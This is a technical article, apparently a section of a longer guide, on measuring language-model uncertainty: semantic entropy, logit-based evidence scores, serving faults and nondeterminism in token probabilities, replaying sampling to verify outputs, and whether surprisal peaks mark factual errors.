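3. Compare the next answer with one member of each existing cluster. A smaller language model reads the two answers, each with the question attached, and judges whether the first implies the second. It then judges the pair in the opposite direction.
4. If each answer implies the other, add the new answer to that cluster. If it matches none of the clusters, start a new one.
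5. After sorting all the answers, add up the probabilities in each cluster and calculate the entropy of the totals.

SE = −Σ p(cluster) ln p(cluster)

The question has to be attached to each answer because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and implies nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". If sameness of meaning is transitive, each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each cluster.

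In the paper's example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy of the three strings is 0.94 nats. The first two mean the same thing, so merging them gives clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", no answers would merge and the semantic entropy would also be 0.94.

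Anyone implementing the method should weight the clusters by their probability, as in the formula above. The paper also prints an estimator that weights the clusters' surprisals equally, which, applied as printed to this example, gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33. A version that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024 doesn't use token probabilities. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that it uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster. It therefore works with services that return only text, but with ten samples the smallest nonzero share it can assign is a tenth.

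In the original experiments, Kuhn and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter OPT model, an early open model from Meta, on trivia questions. Ten sampled answers to a question had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model answered it wrongly and 1.89 when it answered correctly. Semantic entropy ranked a random correct answer as more certain than a random wrong one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting the distinct meanings alone reached 79%, so much of the benefit came from grouping answers by meaning. On 300 answers that the researchers labeled by hand, the grouping was right 92.7% of the time for the trivia questions and 95.5% for questions about a given passage.

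Later work found cases that the clustering handles badly. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) shows how compatible answers of different precision can inflate the score. In its example, "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the other way round, so the two-way test puts them in separate clusters. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found the method less effective on longer one-sentence answers because it ignores how similar the answers are within a cluster and how far apart the clusters are. It treats two descriptions of the same event that differ in one minor detail as no closer than two unrelated ones.

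A more basic problem arises when every sample makes the same mistake. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a question on which all five sampled answers were wrong in the same way, so they formed one cluster and the semantic entropy was zero. In an illustrative experiment with a very small Qwen model, Liang and colleagues found that the sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, even though the model's internal state resembled its state on uncertain questions. Grouping answers by meaning keeps different wordings of the same answer from counting as competing alternatives, but it cannot reveal an alternative that does not appear in the samples.

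### Several good answers or a lack of knowledge

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, as when a question has several good answers, and remains however much the model learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Liang and colleagues point out that the division depends on what counts as an output, since two wordings of one answer are different token sequences with the same meaning. A single model's distribution also doesn't separate the two kinds. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) states that semantic entropy corresponds to the aleatoric part under a given model, and that measuring the epistemic part would require averaging over many possible sets of model weights.

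For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one correct answer, the second accepts any of several, and the third leaves out information needed to answer it. They applied 16 measures of uncertainty to answers from GPT-4.1 and four open models. They scored each measure by how much the remaining answers improved when they discarded the most uncertain ones. A perfect ordering of the answers scores 1, and a random one scores 0.

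| Measure | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, with underspecified questions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Semantic entropy was barely better than the answer's plain probability in any comparison, although its early results had suggested a much larger advantage. Every measure did worse when questions had several correct answers. If N answers are equally good and a model divides its probability equally among them, each has a surprisal of ln N. With ten good answers, each has a surprisal of 2.3 nats even though nothing is wrong with it. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, doesn't help because the answers mean different things.

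Underspecified questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification and usually picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so measured uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. An ambiguous prompt may therefore produce no visible competition in the answer. The test covered short factual questions and did not include models that write out long reasoning before they answer, so the size of these effects could differ for other kinds of questions or for those models.

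Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that probabilities are inherently unable to distinguish between a model not knowing an answer and knowing several. When they asked Llama 2 to name a president, the most probable first name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377, because the model could continue with many correct names. When they asked about the future of the universe, where the science is unsettled, one answer had a very high probability. Judging by top probability, the model would seem more reliable on the physics question than on naming a president.

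If one model has seen a question three times in training, with the answers a, b and c, and another has seen it 3,000 times, with the same three answers in equal shares, both should divide the probability equally among them, even though the second has seen far more examples. Training also lowers the probability of some correct answers as it raises that of others. An example with the answer "Barack" makes "George" less likely, and vice versa, even when both are correct.

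The candidates can still help show whether a low probability is a problem. Goloburda and colleagues cite earlier work in which the probability of the top answer fell as the number of valid answers grew, while the combined probability of the valid answers stayed about the same. The low probability for "Barack" is no reason for concern if real presidents hold nearly all the probability, but it would be more worrying if invented names were mixed in. This check requires someone who knows which answers are valid, a requirement Ma and colleagues wanted to avoid.

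### Raw logits as evidence

Ma and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty directly from the logits. Their method, LogTokU, treats a high logit as evidence that the model encountered similar cases in training. It takes the K largest logits, α_1 to α_K, and uses them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities. With α_0 as the sum of the K logits, the two kinds of uncertainty are

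AU = −Σ (α_k / α_0) · (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1))

EU = K / Σ (α_k + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. AU, the aleatoric part, is high when the evidence is evenly divided among the candidates. EU, the epistemic part, is high when there is little evidence in total. Each can be high or low, giving four cases, which Ma and colleagues illustrate mostly with a medical answer from Llama 2.

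| | Low EU (much evidence) | High EU (little evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| **Low AU** | One well-supported token, as in the fixed phrase "has been" | One token stands out despite weak support, as when the model repeats a drug name from earlier in the text |
| **High AU** | Several well-supported tokens, as with a comma that many words could replace | No token has much support, as when the model recommends chromium for diabetes |

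A token's reliability is 1 / (AU × EU), where AU is aleatoric uncertainty and EU is epistemic uncertainty, so only a token high in both gets a very low score. An answer's score is the average reliability of its least reliable tokens.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LogTokU separated correct from incorrect answers better than entropy did in all six Llama models tested. Its ranking accuracy, where chance is 50%, was between 70% and 80%, which was 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points above entropy. Semantic entropy scored between 49% and 63%. These figures depend on an automatic similarity score to determine which answers are correct. With a language model grading the answers instead, LogTokU's advantage over entropy shrank to between 0.4 and 5.8 points. For the largest Llama 2 model, LogTokU and the frequency-based version of semantic entropy both scored 56.7%.

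A second experiment was closer to the original problem. The models assigned emotions to tweets that could have more than one correct label, and each method determined when to add a second label. LogTokU scored highest with every model, for example 86.2% against 74.9% for entropy with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. But the competing rules were weak. One added a second label when the top probability was high, which leaves little probability for any other label. The entropy rule added one when entropy was high, which can mean either two strong candidates or probability spread across many. A rule that added the second label when it had substantial probability would have been a more informative comparison.

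Another objection is that adding a constant to every logit changes EU and the reliability score but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two models could behave identically on every input and still get different scores. Ma and colleagues raise this problem themselves, comparing logits of 20 and 18 with logits of 30 and 28. Both pairs give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Under the formulas, however, EU falls from 0.050 for the first pair to 0.033 for the second, and the reliability score rises from 29 to 44. AU is about 0.68 for both pairs, close to the 0.69 nats of a fair coin, although the entropy of the actual probabilities is only 0.37. The AU formula divides the logits by their sum without taking exponentials first, so it gives the two alternatives nearly equal weight although one is much more probable.

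They reply that training constrains the logits, even though adding a constant to all of them leaves the final probabilities unchanged. They show that a training step on a correct token raises its logit and lowers the others, so the sum of the largest logits grows with training. The derivation treats the logits as if training adjusted them directly. Each adjustment in the derivation depends only on the probabilities, so training does not favor logits of 30 and 28 over 20 and 18. It also implies that the sum of all the logits in the vocabulary stays the same, since the increase for the correct token equals the combined decrease for the rest.

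If the sum of the logits were fixed, they would contain no information beyond the full set of probabilities, because anyone could recover them by taking the logarithm of every probability and adding the one constant that restores the known sum. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) found an average logit close to zero, but its experiments used classifiers, not language models. Real training changes weights that many contexts share, so the sum could drift. Whether that drift tracks knowledge is an empirical question. Liang and colleagues treat logits and probabilities as two descriptions of the same prediction.

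This suggests another explanation for LogTokU's results. The leading logits may be informative because they are much higher than those of thousands of implausible tokens. The full distribution contains that information, but a record of only the top five probabilities omits it. Comparing LogTokU with a measure based on the full set of log probabilities would help test this explanation.

Even if high logits reflect experience, they do not necessarily reflect knowledge, because a misconception that appears 3,000 times in the training data would accumulate evidence in the same way as a fact. Ma and colleagues also say that the method does not work for distilled models, which learn from another model's probabilities and so lose the scale of its logits. That is a concern for *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which uses similar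 evidence scores from a stand-in model when the original model's logits are unavailable. The scores might still be useful, but they need testing on the stand-in model.

Changing the question may be a simpler way to tell whether a model knows several answers or none. Goloburda and colleagues made their single-answer questions by adding a detail that only one of the valid answers fits, and an analyst can do the same. If "Name a president" spreads probability across many names, the analyst can ask for the sixteenth president. If nearly all the probability moves to "Abraham", at least one of the competing names was an answer the model could identify. If the names remain spread out, the model probably lacks the fact. Asking about several of the candidates is more informative, because a model can know one president's number and not another's.

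## Unlikely tokens from sampling, faulty serving or inserted text

An improbable token can be an unlucky draw from sampling, the result of a fault in the serving software, which runs the model and samples its tokens, or text that someone else inserted into the answer. All three can produce the same peak in a surprisal trace, so the height of the peak does not identify the cause. The model's list of alternatives explains the token only if the model was running correctly and generated the token itself.

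### Telling the causes apart

Random sampling produces isolated surprisal peaks at about the rate the distribution predicts, so one or two very rare tokens in a long answer need no special explanation. But sampling cannot produce a token that truncation should have excluded, so a token like that must have another explanation.

A serving fault usually affects many answers. It may produce too many rare tokens, or it may skip the most probable token too often. The second problem is easy to miss because each replacement can look reasonable. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 positions. Correct sampling would choose a different token about 10 times, with a standard deviation of 3. If the answer has a different token at 30 of those positions, something is wrong with the sampling, even if no single word looks strange.

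Inserted text tends to span many tokens. A developer can write the start of an answer for the model to continue (a prefill), and a user can edit an earlier answer before continuing the conversation. Surprisal often peaks at the first inserted token, then falls as the model adapts to the new context. But the average excess of surprisal over entropy tends to stay above zero because the passage follows someone else's habits. If the variance of the surprisal is 1 nat² per token, the average excess over 40 sampled tokens has a standard deviation of 1/√40, or 0.16 nats. A 40-token passage with an average excess of 0.6 nats is therefore nearly four standard deviations above zero. A single unlucky token with an excess of 8 nats would raise the 40-token average by only 0.2 nats.

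| Cause | Typical pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | Isolated peaks at the predicted rate | Repeating the draw with the same random numbers gives the same token |
| Serving fault | Too many rare tokens or too many skipped favorites, across many answers | A trusted copy of the model, given the same random numbers, picks a different token |
| Inserted text | A passage whose surprisal stays above the entropy | The request record shows that the program never sampled the passage |

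The request record matters most for detecting inserted text, because the trace can miss it. A sentence copied from another answer by the same model, or one that the model would probably have written anyway, has no unusual surprisal. The model may also not visibly react to the inserted text.

### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that degraded answers from several versions of Claude in August and September that year. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback. The complaints became more frequent, and in late August the company opened an investigation that found the faults.

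| Fault | Began | Models | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | New routing from September 4 |
| Wrong tokens received high probability | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Rollback on September 2 |
| The most probable token disappeared | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

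The routing fault sent some short requests to servers configured for contexts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

The second fault came from a performance optimization on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The optimization occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. After rolling back the change, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

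The third fault was in approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the most probable tokens and accepts some errors among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. A workaround for another problem had been hiding this bug. The models computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and the token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and added the workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the top-k bug.

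The engineers first saw the problem in Haiku 3.5 and later linked it to user reports about Opus 3. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. They then switched to an exact top-k operation and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that grades only final answers can therefore miss a fault that a token-by-token comparison would catch. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* cites Mike Hearn's comment on the apparent lack of unit tests, which check a single function on known inputs. Such a test might have caught the top-k bug, but only under the right conditions, because whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were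 on.

Running a prompt again is therefore a weak test of whether an error came from sampling or from the server. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to reach the same wrong server, and an error that recurs in one session may still be a server fault. With the top-k bug, the same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so a normal second answer does not rule out a server fault either.

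### What a faulty system logs

If the serving software logs the probabilities it samples from, a corrupted distribution makes the wrong token look likely. Suppose the faulty server gives the Thai greeting a probability of 0.7, while a correct server would give it one in a million. The logged surprisal would be 0.36 nats instead of 13.8, so someone searching the log for high surprisal would miss the token.

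If a fault removes the most likely token before sampling, the logged probabilities depend on whether the software records them before or after the removal. Suppose the four leading candidates should have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the fault removes the first. The program rescales the others to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and draws the one at 0.60. A log taken before the removal lists that token at 0.06 and the removed candidate at 0.90, while a log taken afterward lists the token at 0.60 and omits the removed candidate.

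It is safer to rescore the finished text, which means feeding it back through the model and computing the probability of each token. The analyst has to use an implementation known to work, with the same weights and context. If a token is likely in the log but very unlikely after rescoring, the original distribution was probably faulty. If it is unlikely in both, the distribution was probably fine, but the token could still have come from chance, faulty sampling or insertion.

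### Why rescored values differ from logged ones

Two correct implementations rarely give exactly the same probabilities. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Between 16 and 32, bf16, a common 16-bit format, represents numbers in steps of 0.125, so it stores a logit of 20.05 as 20. Raising a rare token's logit by one step of that size raises its probability by about 13%.

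Serving software also organizes the same calculation differently from software used for training or analysis. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) notes that vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, combines some matrix operations that Hugging Face's library may run separately. Some serving programs also quantize the stored results for earlier tokens, keeping them in fewer bits. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) models the combined effect of such differences as a small error added to each logit.

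Even one server can give different results for the same prompt. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab found that variation in batch size, not randomness in the chips, is the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

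With operations that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without this approach and 42 seconds with it, after some optimization. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another serving program, builds on this work to offer a deterministic mode.

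*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that vLLM and Hugging Face's library gave to about 12 million sampled tokens from each of two older Qwen models. One model was dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The paper measured the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which for a rare token is almost the same size as the change in surprisal.

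| Change in log-odds | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of tokens changed by no more than | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| 99.9% of tokens changed by no more than | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Largest change | 2.13 | 19.38 |

For a token with a rescored probability of 5%, the 99% range corresponds to logged values between 3.6% and 6.9% in the dense model, and between 1.8% and 13% in the mixture of experts. The typical size of the change was about the same for confident and unconfident tokens, but its effect on the probability was not. If p is the rescored probability and ε the change in log-odds, then

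rescored / logged = p + (1 − p) · e^ε

With ε = 1, the ratio is 2.63 for a token with probability 0.05 but only 1.002 for a token with probability 0.999. Disagreements therefore appear mainly on unlikely tokens, which are the ones being diagnosed.

Mixture-of-experts models vary more than dense models because a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token. On average, the two programs chose different subnetworks in 3.7 of the model's 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. The errors in individual logits grew with the number of layers where the programs disagreed. Even where they agreed in every layer, the spread of the errors was three times that of the dense model, so Yu and colleagues describe routing as an amplifier and not the only cause.

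A disagreement of 2 nats on one token is weak evidence of a fault in a model like this, since about one token in a thousand moves that far. The Thai greeting in the invented example would have moved by 14.7 nats, which rounding almost never causes. If shifts that large happened repeatedly, rounding could not plausibly explain them.

Rounding can also make an answer that was correctly decoded greedily fail the test of whether each token was the most probable one. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a greedy answer by Qwen3-8B with a sentence that begins "The problem states that". When a second program rescored it, the most probable token after "states" was a colon and a line break, at 0.56, so "that" had at most 0.44. Greedy decoding can therefore produce a token that ranks second after rescoring, but only if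 it is a close second.

The gap disappears if both programs do the arithmetic identically. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports identical probabilities for every token when vLLM and a training program used matching low-level code. Removing the dependence on batch size alone reduced the gap only slightly, because vLLM also split the model across four chips and the training program did not.

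Larger differences often have simpler causes, which an analyst should rule out first. By default, the current version of vLLM logs the raw probabilities the model assigned to tokens, before it applies temperature or repetition penalties, according to vLLM's *v1 guide*. An operator can switch to the processed values, which show how likely the program was to draw each token. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that with top-p sampling, the reported probability can differ from the one used to draw the token.

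Dividing the logits by a temperature τ also divides the gap between any two tokens' log probabilities at the same position by τ. If every gap in the log is twice as large as when the text is rescored at temperature 1, the logged values were probably computed at temperature 0.5. Rounding errors and repetition penalties would not scale all the gaps equally.

Retokenizing saved text can move or remove a peak, as with the unusual split of "marmalade", so the analyst should save the token IDs as well as the text. The chat template, the hidden formatting around the conversation, also has to match the original because it is part of the model's context.

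### Repeating the draw

Rescoring gives a token's probability but cannot show whether the serving program sampled it correctly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks this by repeating the sampling with the same random numbers. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. A value called the seed determines the random numbers, so anyone with the seed, the weights and the sampling code can compute which token should have been chosen.

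In the earlier four-token example, the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the temperature is 1. If the seed gives random numbers of −0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.4, adding them to the logits gives totals of 0.9, 1.1, 0.6 and 1.9. The token "that" has the highest total, so it should be selected although its probability is only 0.08. If the answer contains "that", the program worked correctly and the draw was unlucky. If the answer contains "your", its total is 1.3 below the highest total, so its DiFR score is 1.3. Rounding can cause small scores, but a large score means that something other than the expected draw produced the token.

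The checker needs only one pass over the finished text, and it uses the recorded text as context at every position, so an early difference doesn't disrupt later comparisons. In tests with three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between correct setups. When Karvonen and colleagues quantized a model's weights to 4 bits, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish it from the original almost perfectly. A milder change, storing the results for earlier tokens in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

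They also simulated a sampling bug that picked 1% of tokens uniformly at random from the 32 most likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of tokens that correct truncation would have excluded rose from 0.04% to 0.91%, so most of the random picks were detectable. Picking at random from only the top two was harder to detect, since both candidates are often plausible. In one mixture-of-experts model, the average score could not distinguish this bug from normal differences between chips, but a score based only on the rare large deviations separated them perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

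Average surprisal is a usable substitute when the seed is unavailable, but it needs about five to ten times as many tokens to detect some faults, including quantization. It is also easy to defeat by adjusting the temperature. Quantizing Llama to 4 bits changed its average surprisal, but lowering the temperature to 0.89 restored the normal average. A detector based on that average then did little better than chance, while DiFR still detected the change.

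At temperature zero there are no random numbers to share, so outsiders can check any service that runs an open model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to those of the unquantized model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. An analyst who finds a high score knows that the service differs from the reference but still has to find the cause.

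These checks require the model's weights, and even then, a good match doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and accurately report the resulting probabilities, which would match even though the model never sampled the text.

### Access to token probabilities

People who run an open model themselves have the fullest access. They can record token numbers, seeds and settings, and rescore a text at any time. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, vLLM returns up to 20 alternatives per position by default, and an operator can raise the limit to the entire vocabulary. Generation slows considerably as the number rises, according to the same thread. For long answers, it may be more practical to log a few alternatives and rescore only the suspicious passages in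 full.

The token probabilities available to users of a commercial service depend on the provider and can differ between models from the same company, so it is worth checking the current documentation for the exact model and recording the date. The important details are whether the service returns probabilities, how many alternative tokens it includes, whether it applies temperature before calculating the probabilities, and whether they cover hidden reasoning. If a service returns only text, users cannot compute the model's surprisal, and scoring the text with another model gives that other model's surprisal.

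Hidden reasoning is a problem even when the service returns probabilities for the visible answer. Suppose a model calculates a total of 4,180 in its reasoning and then writes that number in its answer. The number might have a probability of 0.99 with the reasoning in the context, but only 0.001 when rescored without it. The trace would then show a peak of 6.9 nats at a token that was almost certain when the model wrote it.

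## Whether peaks in surprisal mark the errors

Answers that contain peaks in surprisal are wrong more often than answers without them. There is much less evidence that the peaks fall on the words that are wrong. Even when the recorded probabilities are genuine, the highest peaks in a trace often fall on correct words.

### AUROC and the Brier score

Most studies of error detection report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a method could score 1 even if all its confidence values were far too high.

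The Brier score is the average squared difference between a method's confidence (the stated probability that an answer is right) and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.8 adds 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The score also depends on how often the model is right. If only 10% of its answers are right, a method that always gives a confidence of 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.09, even though it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

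### TRACE and the prediction of wrong answers

Averaging over a whole answer can hide a short error, a problem that *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes as dilution. In a 40-token answer, a wrong digit with a surprisal of 4 nats adds only 0.1 nats to the average.

To keep such peaks visible, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, record the surprisal and entropy of every token as the model writes, then combine three measures of risk:

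R = 0.40 · D + 0.40 · M + 0.20 · L

confidence = exp(−R)

D measures entropy with more weight on earlier tokens. M is the highest entropy in any window of four consecutive tokens. L is the total surprisal divided by the fourth root of the number of tokens, which only partly corrects for length. For example, a 16-token answer with a total surprisal of 6 nats has an L of 3. If D is 0.5 and M is 1.2, R is 1.28 and the confidence is 0.28. This confidence score is useful only for ranking answers until someone calibrates it.

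TRACE needs no labeled answers, but a second version, TRACE+, uses some to train a small classifier on features of the same trace, including the entropy of the first three tokens, the overall entropy, whether entropy rises or falls, and the answer's length.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on four tasks: multilingual questions (MLQA), arithmetic word problems (SVAMP), trivia (TriviaQA) and questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The 19 baselines included token probabilities, entropy at various positions, the shape of the trace, statistics from several candidate answers, and scores weighted by meaning. Here are the averages for some of these baselines.

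| Measure | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.716 | 0.181 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.717 | 0.169 |
| Mean entropy | 0.734 | 0.168 |
| Highest entropy | 0.735 | 0.168 |
| Total surprisal | 0.758 | 0.149 |
| TRACE | 0.772 | 0.154 |
| TRACE+ | 0.792 | 0.137 |

The highest peak ranked answers almost exactly as well as the average did, for both probability and entropy. Total surprisal did better than either, and this seems to be mainly because of length, since dividing it by the number of tokens lowered its AUROC to 0.719. TRACE+ also relied on length. Its AUROC fell to 0.757 without that feature but stayed at 0.792 without the features for local surprisal. Length can't fully explain TRACE+'s performance, because it still beat total surprisal within each group of short, medium and long answers. For long answers, though, a score weighted by meaning did slightly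 better than TRACE+, at 0.752 against 0.741.

TRACE+ kept its advantage on seven other models with up to 70 billion parameters, averaging 0.817 on three tasks, compared with 0.764 for the best alternative, which Xu and colleagues chose separately for each model. All of these models are much less capable than current frontier models.

The best evidence that peaks matter comes from grouping about 1,900 answers by average risk, then splitting each group by how far each answer's largest local peak rose above its average. This table gives the share of wrong answers.

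| Average risk | Small spike | Large spike |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 22.4% | 55.4% |
| Middle | 59.1% | 84.3% |
| High | 85.0% | 90.4% |

The answers were only roughly matched on average risk. In the low group, those with large spikes had a somewhat higher average (0.090 against 0.064). In the high group, they had a lower average but were still wrong more often. Length may explain part of the difference, since a longer answer has more chances to contain a spike.

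All of these results concern whole answers. Xu and colleagues say that the peaks "are not direct labels of token-level error". They compared compact errors, which are confined to a number, name or claim, with diffuse errors such as going off topic. TRACE had an AUROC of 0.796 on both, so it evidently doesn't need a compact error to work. TRACE+ did better on compact errors (0.805) than on diffuse ones (0.744), but its results varied by type, with 0.927 for wrong numbers, 0.836 for wrong names and phrases, and only 0.607 for unsupported factual claims.

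Of the four tasks, TruthfulQA had the weakest results, with an AUROC of 0.641 for TRACE and 0.654 for TRACE+. The model got only 86 of 817 questions right, so predicting that rate for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.094. TRACE+ improved on this only slightly, to 0.091. A model can repeat a common misconception with high probability, in which case the trace has no peak.

Peaks may also be less useful in longer answers. *REWIND* (2026) measured entropy in repeated solutions to MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Mean entropy was best at separating right from wrong solutions, with an AUROC of 0.746, ahead of the highest entropy and the largest jump in entropy between neighboring tokens. This is plausible because long solutions contain peaks whether or not they are right.

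### Texts with marked errors

Testing whether surprisal peaks fall on errors requires texts in which the errors are marked. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked models for long, detailed answers on subjects such as people, court cases and scientific topics. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date and citation in the answers and marked those it could not support.

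The study compared token probabilities with probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's activations as input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes before its prediction. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. A LoRA probe also adds a small set of trained weights to the model. Each item's score was its highest token score. Here is the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

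| Test | Perplexity | Entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |

Probabilities did better on short answers, where the test scored only the name or phrase that answered the question. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, entropy scored 0.938 on trivia, compared with 0.918 for the linear probe. On long answers, the probes did clearly better for both models.

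A detector with an AUROC of 0.71 can miss most errors and still raise many false alarms. At a threshold that flags 10% of correct items, entropy caught 30% of the wrong ones in the 70B model's long factual answers, and the LoRA probe caught 72%. If 150 of 1,000 items were wrong, entropy would flag 45 of them along with 85 correct items, so about a third of its flags would be right. The LoRA probe would flag 108 wrong items and also 85 correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider even the LoRA probe too unreliable for practical use.

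The probes had one advantage in this comparison, because they were trained on about 25,000 labeled answers and the probability scores had no training. The probes may also have learned some of the labeling process's systematic mistakes. In a check on 100 passages with deliberately inserted errors, that process found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The gap between probabilities and probes also depends on the task. In the TRACE experiments, which graded whole answers, a probe of internal states had an AUROC of 0.766, slightly below TRACE.

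A probe on one model can assess text written by another. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on answers by other models, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC for answers by the probe's own model. Someone who has only the text of an answer can therefore run it through an open model with a trained probe, although the result doesn't measure the original model's confidence.

Some errors have no clear location. A false statement that one real person taught another contains no invented name to mark, whereas the error in "born in 2002" may be only in the last two digits. People also disagree about where errors begin and end. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) compared surprisal with the passages that several professional editors changed in the same translations. For English to Italian, surprisal matched the edits about as well as the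 editors who agreed least matched each other, and clearly less well than the editors matched each other on average.

In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units and labeled 15% of them as wrong. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date was right but the place was wrong. Surprisal and entropy computed with Llama3-8B each had an AUROC of 0.57 at identifying the wrong units, barely better than guessing.

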